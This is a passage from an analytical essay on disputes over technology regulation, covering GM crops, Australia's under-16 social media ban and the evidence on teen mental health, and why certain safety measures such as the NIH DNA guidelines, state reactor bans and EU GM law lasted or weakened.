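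Even Greenpeace was sometimes right. In 2012 it publicised an American-led experiment in which Chinese children had eaten Golden Rice. The children had absorbed the vitamin well, but the researchers could not show that the parents had known the rice was genetically modified, and the journal retracted the paper in 2015. The case is a strong example of why people wanted to know who would be held responsible for mistakes.

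The label doesn't fit other opponents either, but for different reasons. The American branch of Slow Food, a movement for traditional cooking and farming, answered it in an article called "We Are Not Luddites", quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *GMO-Luddite debate*. The branch's director praised knowledge handed down over generations and complained of "new, centralizing short cuts". This preference for older ways of farming could fairly be called nostalgic, but it isn't opposition to technical progress in general. The label was false for the ambivalent shoppers in the European discussion groups, who made up a much larger share of the public than activists did. Politicians and supermarkets were mainly worried about losing these shoppers.

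### The same charge on two continents

Opponents of GM crops were called anti-science in both Europe and the United States, and the public was uneasy in both. Nearly two-thirds of the Americans whom Scott and colleagues surveyed opposed GM food, even though it was widespread in their country. So neither the accusation nor public opinion is enough to explain why American farmers went on planting these crops and European farmers didn't.

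Timing helped the American companies, because farmers had planted millions of hectares of GM crops before most people noticed. Americans had also not experienced a food scandal on the scale of BSE. The US government decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label, and federal law required no disclosure until much later, so shoppers who disliked GM food could not easily avoid it.

Opponents had many more ways to win in the European Union. A handful of governments could block an approval, and some governments had Green ministers by 1999. A national government could also ban a crop on its own territory. British supermarkets sold much of their food under their own names, so a campaign could embarrass a chain directly. Once one chain had dropped GM ingredients, its rivals had little reason to keep them, since herbicide-resistant soya made weeding easier for American farmers but didn't benefit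 British shoppers.

This fits Herbert Kitschelt's explanation of the nuclear disputes, that movements do well where the political system gives them an opening. Work by Marris and colleagues also supports it, since they found nearly the same worries in all five countries, although the public dispute was fierce in Britain and France and much quieter in Spain, where farmers had begun growing GM maize in 1998.

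The most prominent accusations also came too late to affect the EU's halt on new GM crops. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, warned in 2002 against a retreat into anti-scientific attitudes and told the Royal Society that Indian scientists thought Europe had "gone soft on science". The next year President George W. Bush said that Europeans had blocked new crops because of "unfounded, unscientific fears". His government took the EU to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay but did not rule on whether GM food was safe. European farmers still planted very few GM crops, and the EU has only recently moved towards easier rules for some gene-edited plants.

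In 1998 Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds, spent millions of dollars on advertisements in Europe to persuade the public. That autumn a pollster working for Monsanto told the company that British support for GM food was still collapsing. Monsanto's supporters often said that GM crops would feed the world, but people in the discussion groups thought that claim was a marketing ploy.

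## Social media: from moral panic to age limits

Social media was much harder to give up than GM soya, which European supermarkets could drop without most customers missing it. By the late 2010s billions of people used social media, including most teenagers in rich countries, and researchers disagreed about whether it did teenagers much harm. Yet in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms, and other governments soon moved to do the same.

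Over thirty years, opponents of limits on the internet had accused the people who wanted them first of standing in the way of the future, later of panic, and then of censorship.

### Governments "of the past"

In February 1996 President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send "indecent" material to children online. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead who had helped found a group for civil liberties online, replied with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Claiming to speak for the future, he cast governments as opponents of progress, telling them, "I ask you of the past to leave us alone." But civil-liberties lawyers defeated the law's ban on indecency with a different argument, persuading the Supreme Court in 1997 that adults would lose access to lawful speech.

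In May 2011 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, told technology executives in Paris that governments had to set rules for the internet. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, answered that "you can't isolate some things you like about the internet" and control the rest. That December the law professors Mark Lemley, David Levine and David Post published *Don't Break the Internet*, which attacked two online piracy bills in Congress. The title was partly literal, because the bills would have interfered with the system that turns a website's name into an address. Engineers could check that claim but not Zuckerberg's, which would rule out almost any law.

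### "Techlash" and "moral panic"

Facebook lost much of its good reputation after the 2016 American election, and more in 2018, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Journalists called the turn against technology companies the "techlash". In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, called the techlash "a Threat to Growth and Progress" in the title of a guide for policymakers. The foundation objected to proposals as different as breaking up large companies and banning facial recognition, and treated them as signs of one hostile attitude.

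Critics of limits for children more often spoke of a "moral panic", meaning public alarm out of proportion to the harm that sets it off. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972. Alice Marwick, who studies the internet, applied it to social media in *To Catch a Predator? The MySpace Moral Panic* (2008), which discussed a bill to make schools and libraries block social networking sites.

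Calling concern about social media a "moral panic" implies that the harm is smaller than people fear, a claim that evidence can test. The phrase can still insult parents, much as "nuclear phobia" insulted people who feared reactors.

### How much harm?

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that childhood changed between about 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. He thinks they slept less, saw less of their friends and found it harder to concentrate, and that girls suffered most from comparing themselves with others. In an American government survey, the share of teenage girls who had experienced major depression in the past year rose from about 12 per cent in 2010 to 29 per cent in 2021. Haidt wants children to have no smartphone before high school, no social media before 16 and no phones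 at school. Although he has been accused of panicking about children's safety, he also wants them to play more without adults watching.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*. She wrote that its claim that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness was "not supported by science", and the summary above her review included a warning about "rising hysteria". Odgers argued that researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small or mixed ones, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. She thought poverty, violence and other problems deserved more attention. Haidt replied that problems in America can't explain why girls in several other countries became more depressed at about the same time.

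In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, two psychologists in Britain, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. This is the most quoted figure in the dispute. They analysed the data in thousands of different ways, because researchers can get different results by making different reasonable choices. Future, a magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported this as showing that "technology alone has an insubstantial effect on young people's psychological well-being", and repeated a comparison between technology use and eating potatoes.

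Jean Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues reanalysed data of this kind in 2022. They separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys, and found correlations of up to about 0.2 for girls. The earlier figure of 0.4 per cent is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

Percentages of variation are a poor guide to importance, even when they are as small as these two. Suppose one teenager in five is depressed and half of all teenagers are heavy users of social media. With a correlation of 0.06, about 22 per cent of heavy users and 18 per cent of the others would be depressed. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures would be 28 and 12 per cent. Either gap would matter a great deal if social media caused it.

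Several studies have tried to measure how social media affects mental health. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 of a standard deviation. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. Compared with people who left for only a week, their emotional state improved by 0.06 of a standard deviation for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

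These results suggest that social media does some harm, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in depression among American girls. If depressed people are those at one end of a bell curve, the whole curve must shift by about 0.6 of a standard deviation for their share to rise from 12 to 29 per cent. That is roughly seven times the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Haidt can answer that these studies covered students and adults, and that 13-year-olds may be more vulnerable. He can also say that someone who quits alone still has friends who are always on their phones, so the experiment misses what would happen if everyone quit. Orben is helping to run a trial in Bradford, in northern England, that should be a better test because it limits social media for whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15.

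Recent reviews haven't settled the matter. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note that reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations, but accept that social comparison and unsuitable content could harm young adolescents. In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude that the evidence does not support "a simple screen-time model". They think the risk depends more on how vulnerable teenagers are, what they see and whether their use is compulsive. If they are right, people who raise a general alarm about phones and people who are reassured by averages are both overlooking the teenagers who are in trouble.

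### Radio, comics and the boulder

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) also explains why people keep having this argument. The paper begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Preston compared them to alcoholics, though parents today would probably be glad for their children to listen to radio plays.

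Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology becomes popular and people worry about what it does to the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them look like defenders of children, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start again from nothing, because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people. They first ask whether the technology harms all children, and only later which children and which uses.
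4. Before they have useful answers, another technology arrives and everyone worries about that.

Sisyphus, in Greek myth, had to push a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolled back down.

Much of this fits the history. Researchers have asked about addiction to radio, comics, television, video games and social media in turn. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency in 1954, and politicians acted on his work, but delinquency continued. The scientific dispute between Haidt and Odgers also looks like the third stage.

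But the cycle does not show that the earlier worries about radio, comics and television were false. In Orben's account, evidence never settled any of them, and people moved on to the next technology. Social media also differs from radio, because a radio station could not watch what each child did and choose the next programme to keep that child listening. And the worry had spread to young people themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Harris Poll and Haidt's team, nearly half of American adults aged 18 to 27 wished that nobody had invented TikTok.

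Orben calls the precautionary principle "a very extreme and laborsome solution" that could hold back useful technology. But she also cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of life that controlling it is slow and expensive. She concludes that governments may have to gamble, because good enough evidence will never arrive in time.

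### Haugen, the parents and the Senate

Evidence about companies changed the politics more than evidence about teenagers' average wellbeing did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of the company's internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the authorities. One 2019 slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

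Facebook replied that the figure referred to girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems it had asked about, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The objection was reasonable, because a survey of girls' own opinions can't show what caused their distress. But senators could now ask why the company had not disclosed its findings. Haugen told them in October 2021 that social media could be safer and more enjoyable. She had worked at Google and Pinterest as well as Facebook, so it would have been hard to dismiss her as a Luddite.

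Parents whose children had died also changed the discussion. Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about suicide and self-harm. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg apologised to parents who were holding photographs of their children. It is difficult to dismiss these parents' concerns as panic, although their cases don't show how often social media does this kind of harm.

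In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Hardly any senator was willing to argue that the bill would hold back progress. The main objection, which the American Civil Liberties Union raised, was that companies afraid of lawsuits would remove lawful material, such as advice for gay teenagers. Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, had made this objection more plausible in 2023 by talking about protecting children from transgender influence.

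The House of Representatives did not vote on the Senate's bill before that Congress ended. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said he supported the principle but worried about free speech. An industry group that includes Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had also lobbied against the bill, so it is hard to say how much the censorship argument mattered. But that argument clearly gave Republicans a more respectable reason to hesitate than protecting innovation did.

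Two juries ruled against social media companies in 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. They had to decide whether the platforms had harmed one person, which studies of 350,000 adolescents can't show. They found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The woman's lawyers had focused on design features such as endless feeds because American law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Meta appealed, and YouTube did the same in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In a separate child safety case brought by the state, a New Mexico jury ordered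 Meta to pay $375 million.

### Australia's age limit

Haidt's book had a direct influence in Australia. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, proposed a state age limit in 2024 after his wife read the book and told him to do something. News Corp's newspapers, which were in a dispute with Meta over payment for news, campaigned for a national limit. In October more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". Parliament passed the national limit the next month.

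The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. Courts can fine companies that fail to do so, but children and parents face no penalty. The platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's internet regulator.

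That number made the law sound more effective than it was, partly because one child can have several accounts. eSafety surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The figures below come from *Early days, early insights* (2026) and a summary, both by eSafety.

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
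| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that those without social media miss out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who supported the age limit | 68.6% | 68.1% |

About half of the children who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a smaller study of 408 adolescents, published in the *British Medical Journal*, which found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms. Some used fake accounts or a relative's.

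Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or in what they did offline. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had hoped to see more of them "playing outside with their friends", according to Internet Retailing. This result is almost no evidence for or against Haidt's view, because only about 4 per cent of children had stopped using social media. If stopping improved each of those children's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by only about 0.004, too little for a survey of about a thousand families to detect. The small drop in the fear of missing out is more encouraging for Haidt, who argues that children use social media largely because other children do.

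In June 2026 the government responded to the poor results by proposing to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*, 2026). By October the regulator was using new powers to prepare a case over five services but had filed nothing (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). It must prove in court that a company did not take reasonable steps; as it had earlier told senators, "we do not have a fine-issuing button" (eSafety, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). In December Meta said it had removed more than 1.5 million accounts, twice as many as it had reported in August (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026).

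Other countries moved to adopt age limits before eSafety published its evaluation of Australia's in July. On 11 June, the Irish Times' *What steps have other countries taken to protect children online?* (2026) reported on Canada's plan to ban under-16s. Britain announced its own ban within days, as Husain noted in *The UK has just banned social media for under-16s*. Xinhua also lists France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey among the countries working on similar laws. In February, a scientific journal had asked for more care in its editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

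### "Censorship"

Opponents of the Australian law have seldom called its supporters enemies of technology. When Albanese's government introduced the bill in November 2024, Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that it looked like "a backdoor way to control access to the Internet by all Australians". The message board Reddit and a libertarian group challenged the law in Australia's High Court, which heard the case in November 2026. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "a profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). Noah Jones, a teenager and former plaintiff, told reporters the ban was a "stepping stone" to censorship (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

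The government's lawyer replied that the age limit was a modest and justified curb on political expression, which at least accepts that it has drawbacks. Under-16s lose a place to discuss politics, and adults may have to prove their age. But the government used a label of its own when it complained of a "sustained ideological attack", in words from the headline of TechRadar's *‘A profound restriction on political debate’*.

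The American government has made the same charge against European rules, and has much more power to act on it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission objected to X's misleading blue ticks, its poor public record of advertisements and its refusal to share data with researchers. Vice-President J. D. Vance had complained beforehand that the EU was punishing X for not engaging in censorship, but none of the Commission's objections was about removing opinions. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on a former EU commissioner who had championed the law and on four campaigners against online hatred and disinformation. American officials also attacked Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and keep children away from pornography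 and material that encourages suicide.

The charge of censorship has some basis. If regulators can fine a company for leaving up harmful posts, it has a reason to take down harmless ones too, and some of the European rules do concern speech. But the fine on X is a bad example of censorship. Calling a rule "censorship", like calling its supporters "enemies of progress", can turn a dispute over that rule into an accusation about everything they want.

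### Did children make the difference?

In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance himself made an exception for children, saying it was one thing "to prevent a predator from preying on a child" online and quite another to stop adults from reading what a government considers misinformation. Nearly all Republican senators, including some who denounced European rules, had voted for the Kids Online Safety Act. Congress has protected the data of children under 13 since 1998 but has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law for adults.

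Defending children seems to make limits easier to support, but it also lets supporters insult their opponents. The British politician Nigel Farage promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which he said threatened free speech. In July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, responded by saying that Farage was on the side of people like Jimmy Savile, a notorious sex offender, without addressing his objection.

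But concern for children can't explain why accusations of opposing progress weakened after 2016, because the earlier legislation was also meant to protect children. In 1995, when politicians were most excited about the internet, the Senate voted 84–16 for the ban on indecent material. In 2006 the House voted 410–15 for the bill to block social networking sites in schools and libraries, though the Senate never took it up. Legislators had little fear of the future Barlow described. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine were also trying to protect their children, yet many people called them anti-science.

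Something else must have changed, most likely the companies' reputation. In 1996 most of the internet's expected benefits were still in the future, as nuclear power's had been in 1954. By 2021 parents had used Facebook for years and could judge for themselves whether teenagers' scrolling looked like progress. Haugen's documents then suggested that the company had doubts too. Age limits also let adults keep using social media, so opponents can't easily accuse supporters of wanting to abolish it.

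The supporters have also changed their argument. CNA's *Australia to double fine for flouting teen social media ban* (2026) reports that Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, called the platforms "some of the richest and most powerful companies in the world" and promised to hold them to account. eSafety says the law is partly meant to keep companies with harmful designs away from children "until those services are safer by design". This is the accountability frame that replaced progress in the news about nuclear power after Three Mile Island. A voter can think a company should have to show its product is safe for children without deciding whether Haidt or Odgers is right. In iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, the government compares the law to a minimum drinking age, which people also support although many teenagers drink.

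The comparison shows a drawback of arguing for regulation on children's behalf. An age limit, like a drinking age, restricts who can use a product without changing the product itself. Haugen wanted Facebook to change its product for everyone, and the research that Lim and colleagues reviewed points to harmful content and compulsive use, which do not stop at 16. Noah Jones, who was 15 when he joined the case against the Australian law, has since turned 16, so the law no longer keeps him off the feeds it was meant to protect him from.

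## Which safety measures lasted, and why

Australia's age limit for social media is only a year old, so nobody can tell yet whether it will last. Some measures from the earlier disputes were introduced fifty years ago. Legislatures have since repealed some of them, and others remain formally in place but have become much weaker.

### Rules for gene splicing

The NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976 and began loosening them two years later. The first revision exempted classes of experiments, and by the early 1980s most routine work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed no special containment. In 1981 David Baltimore and the Stanford biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH kept them compulsory but relaxed them again.

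The agency could do all this without asking Congress because the guidelines are a condition of its grants, as NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) notes. A university that breaks them risks losing its research money.

At least one revision made the guidelines stricter. In an April 2024 notice, the NIH (2024) added requirements for organisms with gene drives, which pass an engineered gene to nearly all their offspring and could spread it through a wild population. In August 2026, the agency proposed replacing the guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all biohazards, not just those involving recombinant or synthetic DNA, "while removing red tape for low-risk research". The agency took comments until 19 October, and the old guidelines were still in use in December.

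The Cambridge ordinance of 1977 requires laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, so most of its requirements loosened when the guidelines did. But the city kept its own committee to enforce them, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there, according to Cambridge Day. Bob Neer, a resident who helped write the rules for companies, told the newspaper that people probably found them a nuisance but that they "turned out to be pretty easy to follow". Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, thinks the city's experience with oversight helped attract the industry. Both men may favor the system because they worked on it, but companies did keep coming to Cambridge.

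A durable measure has to be roughly as strict after ten years as it was at first, and neither measure quite qualifies. By 1986 the NIH guidelines were much weaker than the 1976 originals. But if they had stayed as strict, biologists would have had a good reason to get rid of them.

### State bans on new reactors

State restrictions on new nuclear plants stayed strict. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, counts 14 states that adopted them, starting with Rhode Island in 1974 and California in 1976. Some banned new plants outright, and others required a vote of the legislature or a referendum. California and several others allowed no new reactors until the country had a permanent site for the waste.

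California's ban on new nuclear plants survived because the state defended it as an economic measure. Only the federal government may regulate reactor safety, so a ban based on safety would probably have lost when a utility challenged it. In 1983 the Supreme Court accepted that a state could refuse plants because the cost of handling their waste was uncertain. *AB 2647* (2026), an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, recounts the case and reports that the federal government, which was supposed to start taking the waste by 1998, still has no permanent place to store it. The condition for lifting the ban has therefore never been met.

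In April 2016, Wisconsin became the first state to fully repeal its ban on new nuclear plants. Its 1983 law had allowed a new plant only if there was a national store for nuclear waste and the plant would not burden electricity customers. Keith Zukas, who studies news coverage of energy, interviewed political staff, industry representatives, campaigners and editors for *No conflict, no coverage* (Zukas, 2018). Zukas and a team of coders also analysed 451 newspaper stories from the three months before and after the repeal.

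Before the repeal, 39 per cent of the stories came from wire services and 35 per cent were reworked press releases. Politicians were the main source in 53 per cent, energy companies and agencies in 6 per cent, and environmental groups in 3 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the hard news treated nuclear energy as a matter of political procedure, reporting which committee or chamber voted. Of the softer feature stories, a third used the progress frame described by Gamson and Modigliani, and 13 per cent used an environmental frame.

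Rob Kovak, an adviser to a Republican state senator, told Zukas that supporters of the repeal wanted to present the bill as putting Wisconsin on the same footing as other states. He thought worries about Fukushima were "easy to dispel", since Wisconsin doesn't have earthquakes like Japan's. Twenty-five organisations registered in favour of the bill and spent 178 hours lobbying legislators, while five registered against it and spent six hours.

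Zukas shows that reporters barely contested the industry's account, but doesn't show that this changed the result. Republicans controlled both chambers and might have repealed the ban whatever the newspapers wrote. The sample consists of stories that contained the phrase "nuclear energy", and some may have had little to do with the repeal. The editors also had a reason for their lack of interest. Marc Wehrs of the *La Crosse Tribune* said that nuclear power was too expensive and that lifting the ban "doesn't mean anything will actually be built", and ten years later Wisconsin still had no new reactor.

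Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia followed between 2017 and 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. Governor J. B. Pritzker of Illinois had vetoed a repeal in 2023, saying that large reactors were so costly that customers would end up bailing them out, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors*. He then signed a similar measure after the legislature passed it comfortably. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey complained of "outdated laws" and said one required a method of waste disposal that "quite literally, does not exist", according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*.

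Sherrill presented the law as an obstacle to progress, rather than the people who defended it. This is fairer, because anyone can check whether the reasons for a fifty-year-old law still hold. She argued that they didn't, because plants in more than 35 states had stored waste safely in casks for decades. Her opponents could answer that casks are not permanent storage.

California's nuclear ban survived another attempt at repeal in 2026. Shortly before a committee hearing, legislators removed the repeal from a bill and ordered a study of nuclear power instead. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, welcomed the change, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. Seventeen organisations opposed even the study, which they expected to be biased, but the governor signed the bill in September. A similar study in Hawaii had advised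 keeping that state's ban, according to Canary Media. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reported that a New York state senator was planning to propose a new two-year moratorium.

### The nuclear regulator

Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975 so that the agency promoting nuclear power would no longer regulate its safety. The commission had its own engineers and lawyers, and no president fired a commissioner in its first fifty years.

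Congress began to change the NRC's direction in 2024, when it passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. As quoted by the NRC, the act directed it to regulate in a way that is efficient and "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The NRC used to promise "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public in its mission statement. It now describes protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*.

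President Trump went much further. In May 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a "wholesale revision" of the commission's rules, and the next month he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. Gardner reported for Reuters that nearly 30 former officials and employees protested that he was putting politics above safety. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, found that the commission had lost more than a tenth of its staff in a year and that the White House now reviewed its draft rules. Officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, sat on a board overseeing the changes. This partly undid the separation Congress made in 1975.

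The first new rules mostly shorten procedures. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one that lets companies reuse test results from government demonstration reactors, though they must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements. Another is meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year. In November the commission narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to new or especially important questions, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). A larger change may follow. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that the commission had not yet finalized.

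### GM food and children's accounts

The EU's law on approving GM crops dates from 1990, and stricter versions followed in 2001 and 2003. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban a crop on their own territory even if the EU had approved it, and more than half of them did. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made by newer methods of gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding DNA from another species.

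Plant scientists objected that breeders could make many of the same changes by older methods that the law exempts. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed to free gene-edited plants with such changes from most of the GM rules, although companies would still have to label the seed. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides would stay under the stricter rules. The agreement allows two years for preparation, so the old law still covered all these plants in December 2026.

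The United States adopted a much milder rule. In July 2016 Congress passed a law requiring companies to disclose "bioengineered" food. It pre-empted a Vermont law that had required plain labels since the start of that month. Disclosure became compulsory only in 2022, and companies could provide it through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The Agriculture Department can't fine companies that disobey. It can only publish what its auditors found. The department also exempted highly refined food, such as sugar and oil, in which tests find no modified DNA. A federal appeals court ruled in October 2025 that this exemption was unlawful, so the measure may become stricter.

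American states began passing limits on children's use of social media in 2023, too recently for any of these laws to count as durable. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued many of the states, arguing that the laws restrict free speech. Judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent, and blocked one in Utah. Other courts let Mississippi and Florida enforce their laws while the lawsuits continued, and an appeals court upheld most of a California law against addictive feeds at an early stage of the case.

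### The measures compared

The column on who would miss each measure is partly guesswork, because few people announce how much they would mind losing a rule.

| Measure | Legal form | Who can change it | Who bears the cost | Who would miss it | Built-in way to relax | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Condition of research grants | NIH | Laboratories and universities | Biosafety officers, agencies that adopted the guidelines | Yes, NIH can revise them | In use, much looser; replacement drafted |
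| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | City law | City council | Universities and biotechnology firms | Residents, firms that like settled rules | Yes, it follows the NIH | In force |
| State bans on reactors, from 1974 | State laws | Legislatures, sometimes voters | Companies that want to build, their customers | Anti-nuclear groups | Often, but it needs a federal waste store | Six fully repealed, others kept or loosened |
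| NRC safety rules, from 1975 | Federal regulations | NRC, Congress and, increasingly, the White House | Reactor owners and their customers | Neighbours of plants, companies that need public trust | Yes, NRC can revise them | In force, under revision |
| EU law on GM crops, 1990 | EU legislation | Parliament and national governments, on a Commission proposal | Seed companies, breeders and farmers | Environmental groups, organic farmers | Very little | In force; exemption agreed for some edited plants |
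| US food disclosure, 2016 | Federal law | Congress; Agriculture Department for details | Food companies | Shoppers who avoid GM food | Yes, the department sets exemptions | In force, weakly enforced |
| State limits on children's social media, from 2023 | State laws | Legislatures and courts | Platforms, users who must prove their age | Parents' groups | Usually none | Some blocked, some in force |

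With only seven cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose three of the seven measures count as having lasted, and four of the seven share a feature unrelated to whether they lasted. The chance that all three lasting measures have that feature is 4/35, or about 11 per cent. Someone who tries four such features, independent of one another, has a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one that all three share. The seven measures are also among the best known from their disputes, and a list that included every local rule and forgotten regulation might look quite different.

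### Four explanations

The NIH guidelines probably lasted partly because they included a way to relax them. Biologists who found a rule pointless could ask the agency to change it, so they didn't need to attack the whole system. But the EU's law lasted for decades with very little of this flexibility. The kind of flexibility also matters, as California's ban shows. The state could lift it only after the federal government had solved a problem it had failed to solve for decades, so the ban worked much like a permanent one. Rules like this tend to loosen all at once, as New Jersey's did, rather than gradually like the NIH guidelines.

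A staff of its own does not protect a measure from a determined government. The NRC has far more experts than the Cambridge committee, but its size made it a more attractive target for people who blamed it for the lack of new reactors. The state bans needed no staff, because officials had no applications to refuse. Staff probably matter more for enforcing a rule than for preventing its repeal. Cambridge still inspects laboratories, but officials can do little when a company ignores the food disclosure law.

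The table best fits the explanation that safety measures last when they cost little to follow. Cambridge's rules are easy to follow, the NIH guidelines became cheaper to follow each time they were relaxed, and printing a code on a packet costs a food company very little. Limits on social media threaten the platforms' business, and the platforms went to court at once. The EU's law looks like an exception, since it has cost seed companies a great deal. But many of those companies were American, and European supermarkets and shoppers, who had more influence over European governments, hardly noticed the cost.

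The burden a rule imposes also changes. A ban on reactors imposed almost none while utilities had no wish to build any, but it became a heavy one when data centres needed more electricity and governments wanted to burn less coal and gas. Advocates who choose a measure with a light burden so that it will last may therefore be disappointed. The burden can also be light because the measure does very little, as is partly the case with the disclosure law.

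Organised defenders seem to explain why California kept its nuclear ban and Wisconsin repealed its own. In California, 17 groups opposed even a study, while supporters of Wisconsin's ban spent only six hours lobbying. But party control may also explain the difference, since California's legislature is Democratic, Wisconsin's was Republican, and the first four states to repeal their bans all had Republican legislatures. Illinois and New Jersey, however, are Democratic states with active environmental groups, and they also repealed theirs. Parents' groups have vigorously defended the limits on social media, but public support is not supposed to affect whether judges find a law unconstitutional.

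The state bans are the best test of these explanations because 14 states adopted similar measures at around the same time. A researcher could record each state's electricity prices, governing party and lobbying hours for every year, then see what changed before a repeal. Fourteen states is a small sample, but their bans would be easier to compare than rules on food labels and reactors.

### Rules that worked and rules nobody needed to change

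The state bans on new reactors are the clearest example of how a rule can last for fifty years without preventing any harm. Companies stopped ordering reactors for a long time in states without bans as well as in states with them, so the bans can have prevented very few plants. They lasted partly because nobody had a reason to fight them. Repealing them may not lead to many new reactors either. Kaufman points out that New Jersey broke up its monopoly utilities in the 1990s, and that nuclear construction has stalled in every state that did so, because companies competing on price can't easily take the risk of building a reactor.

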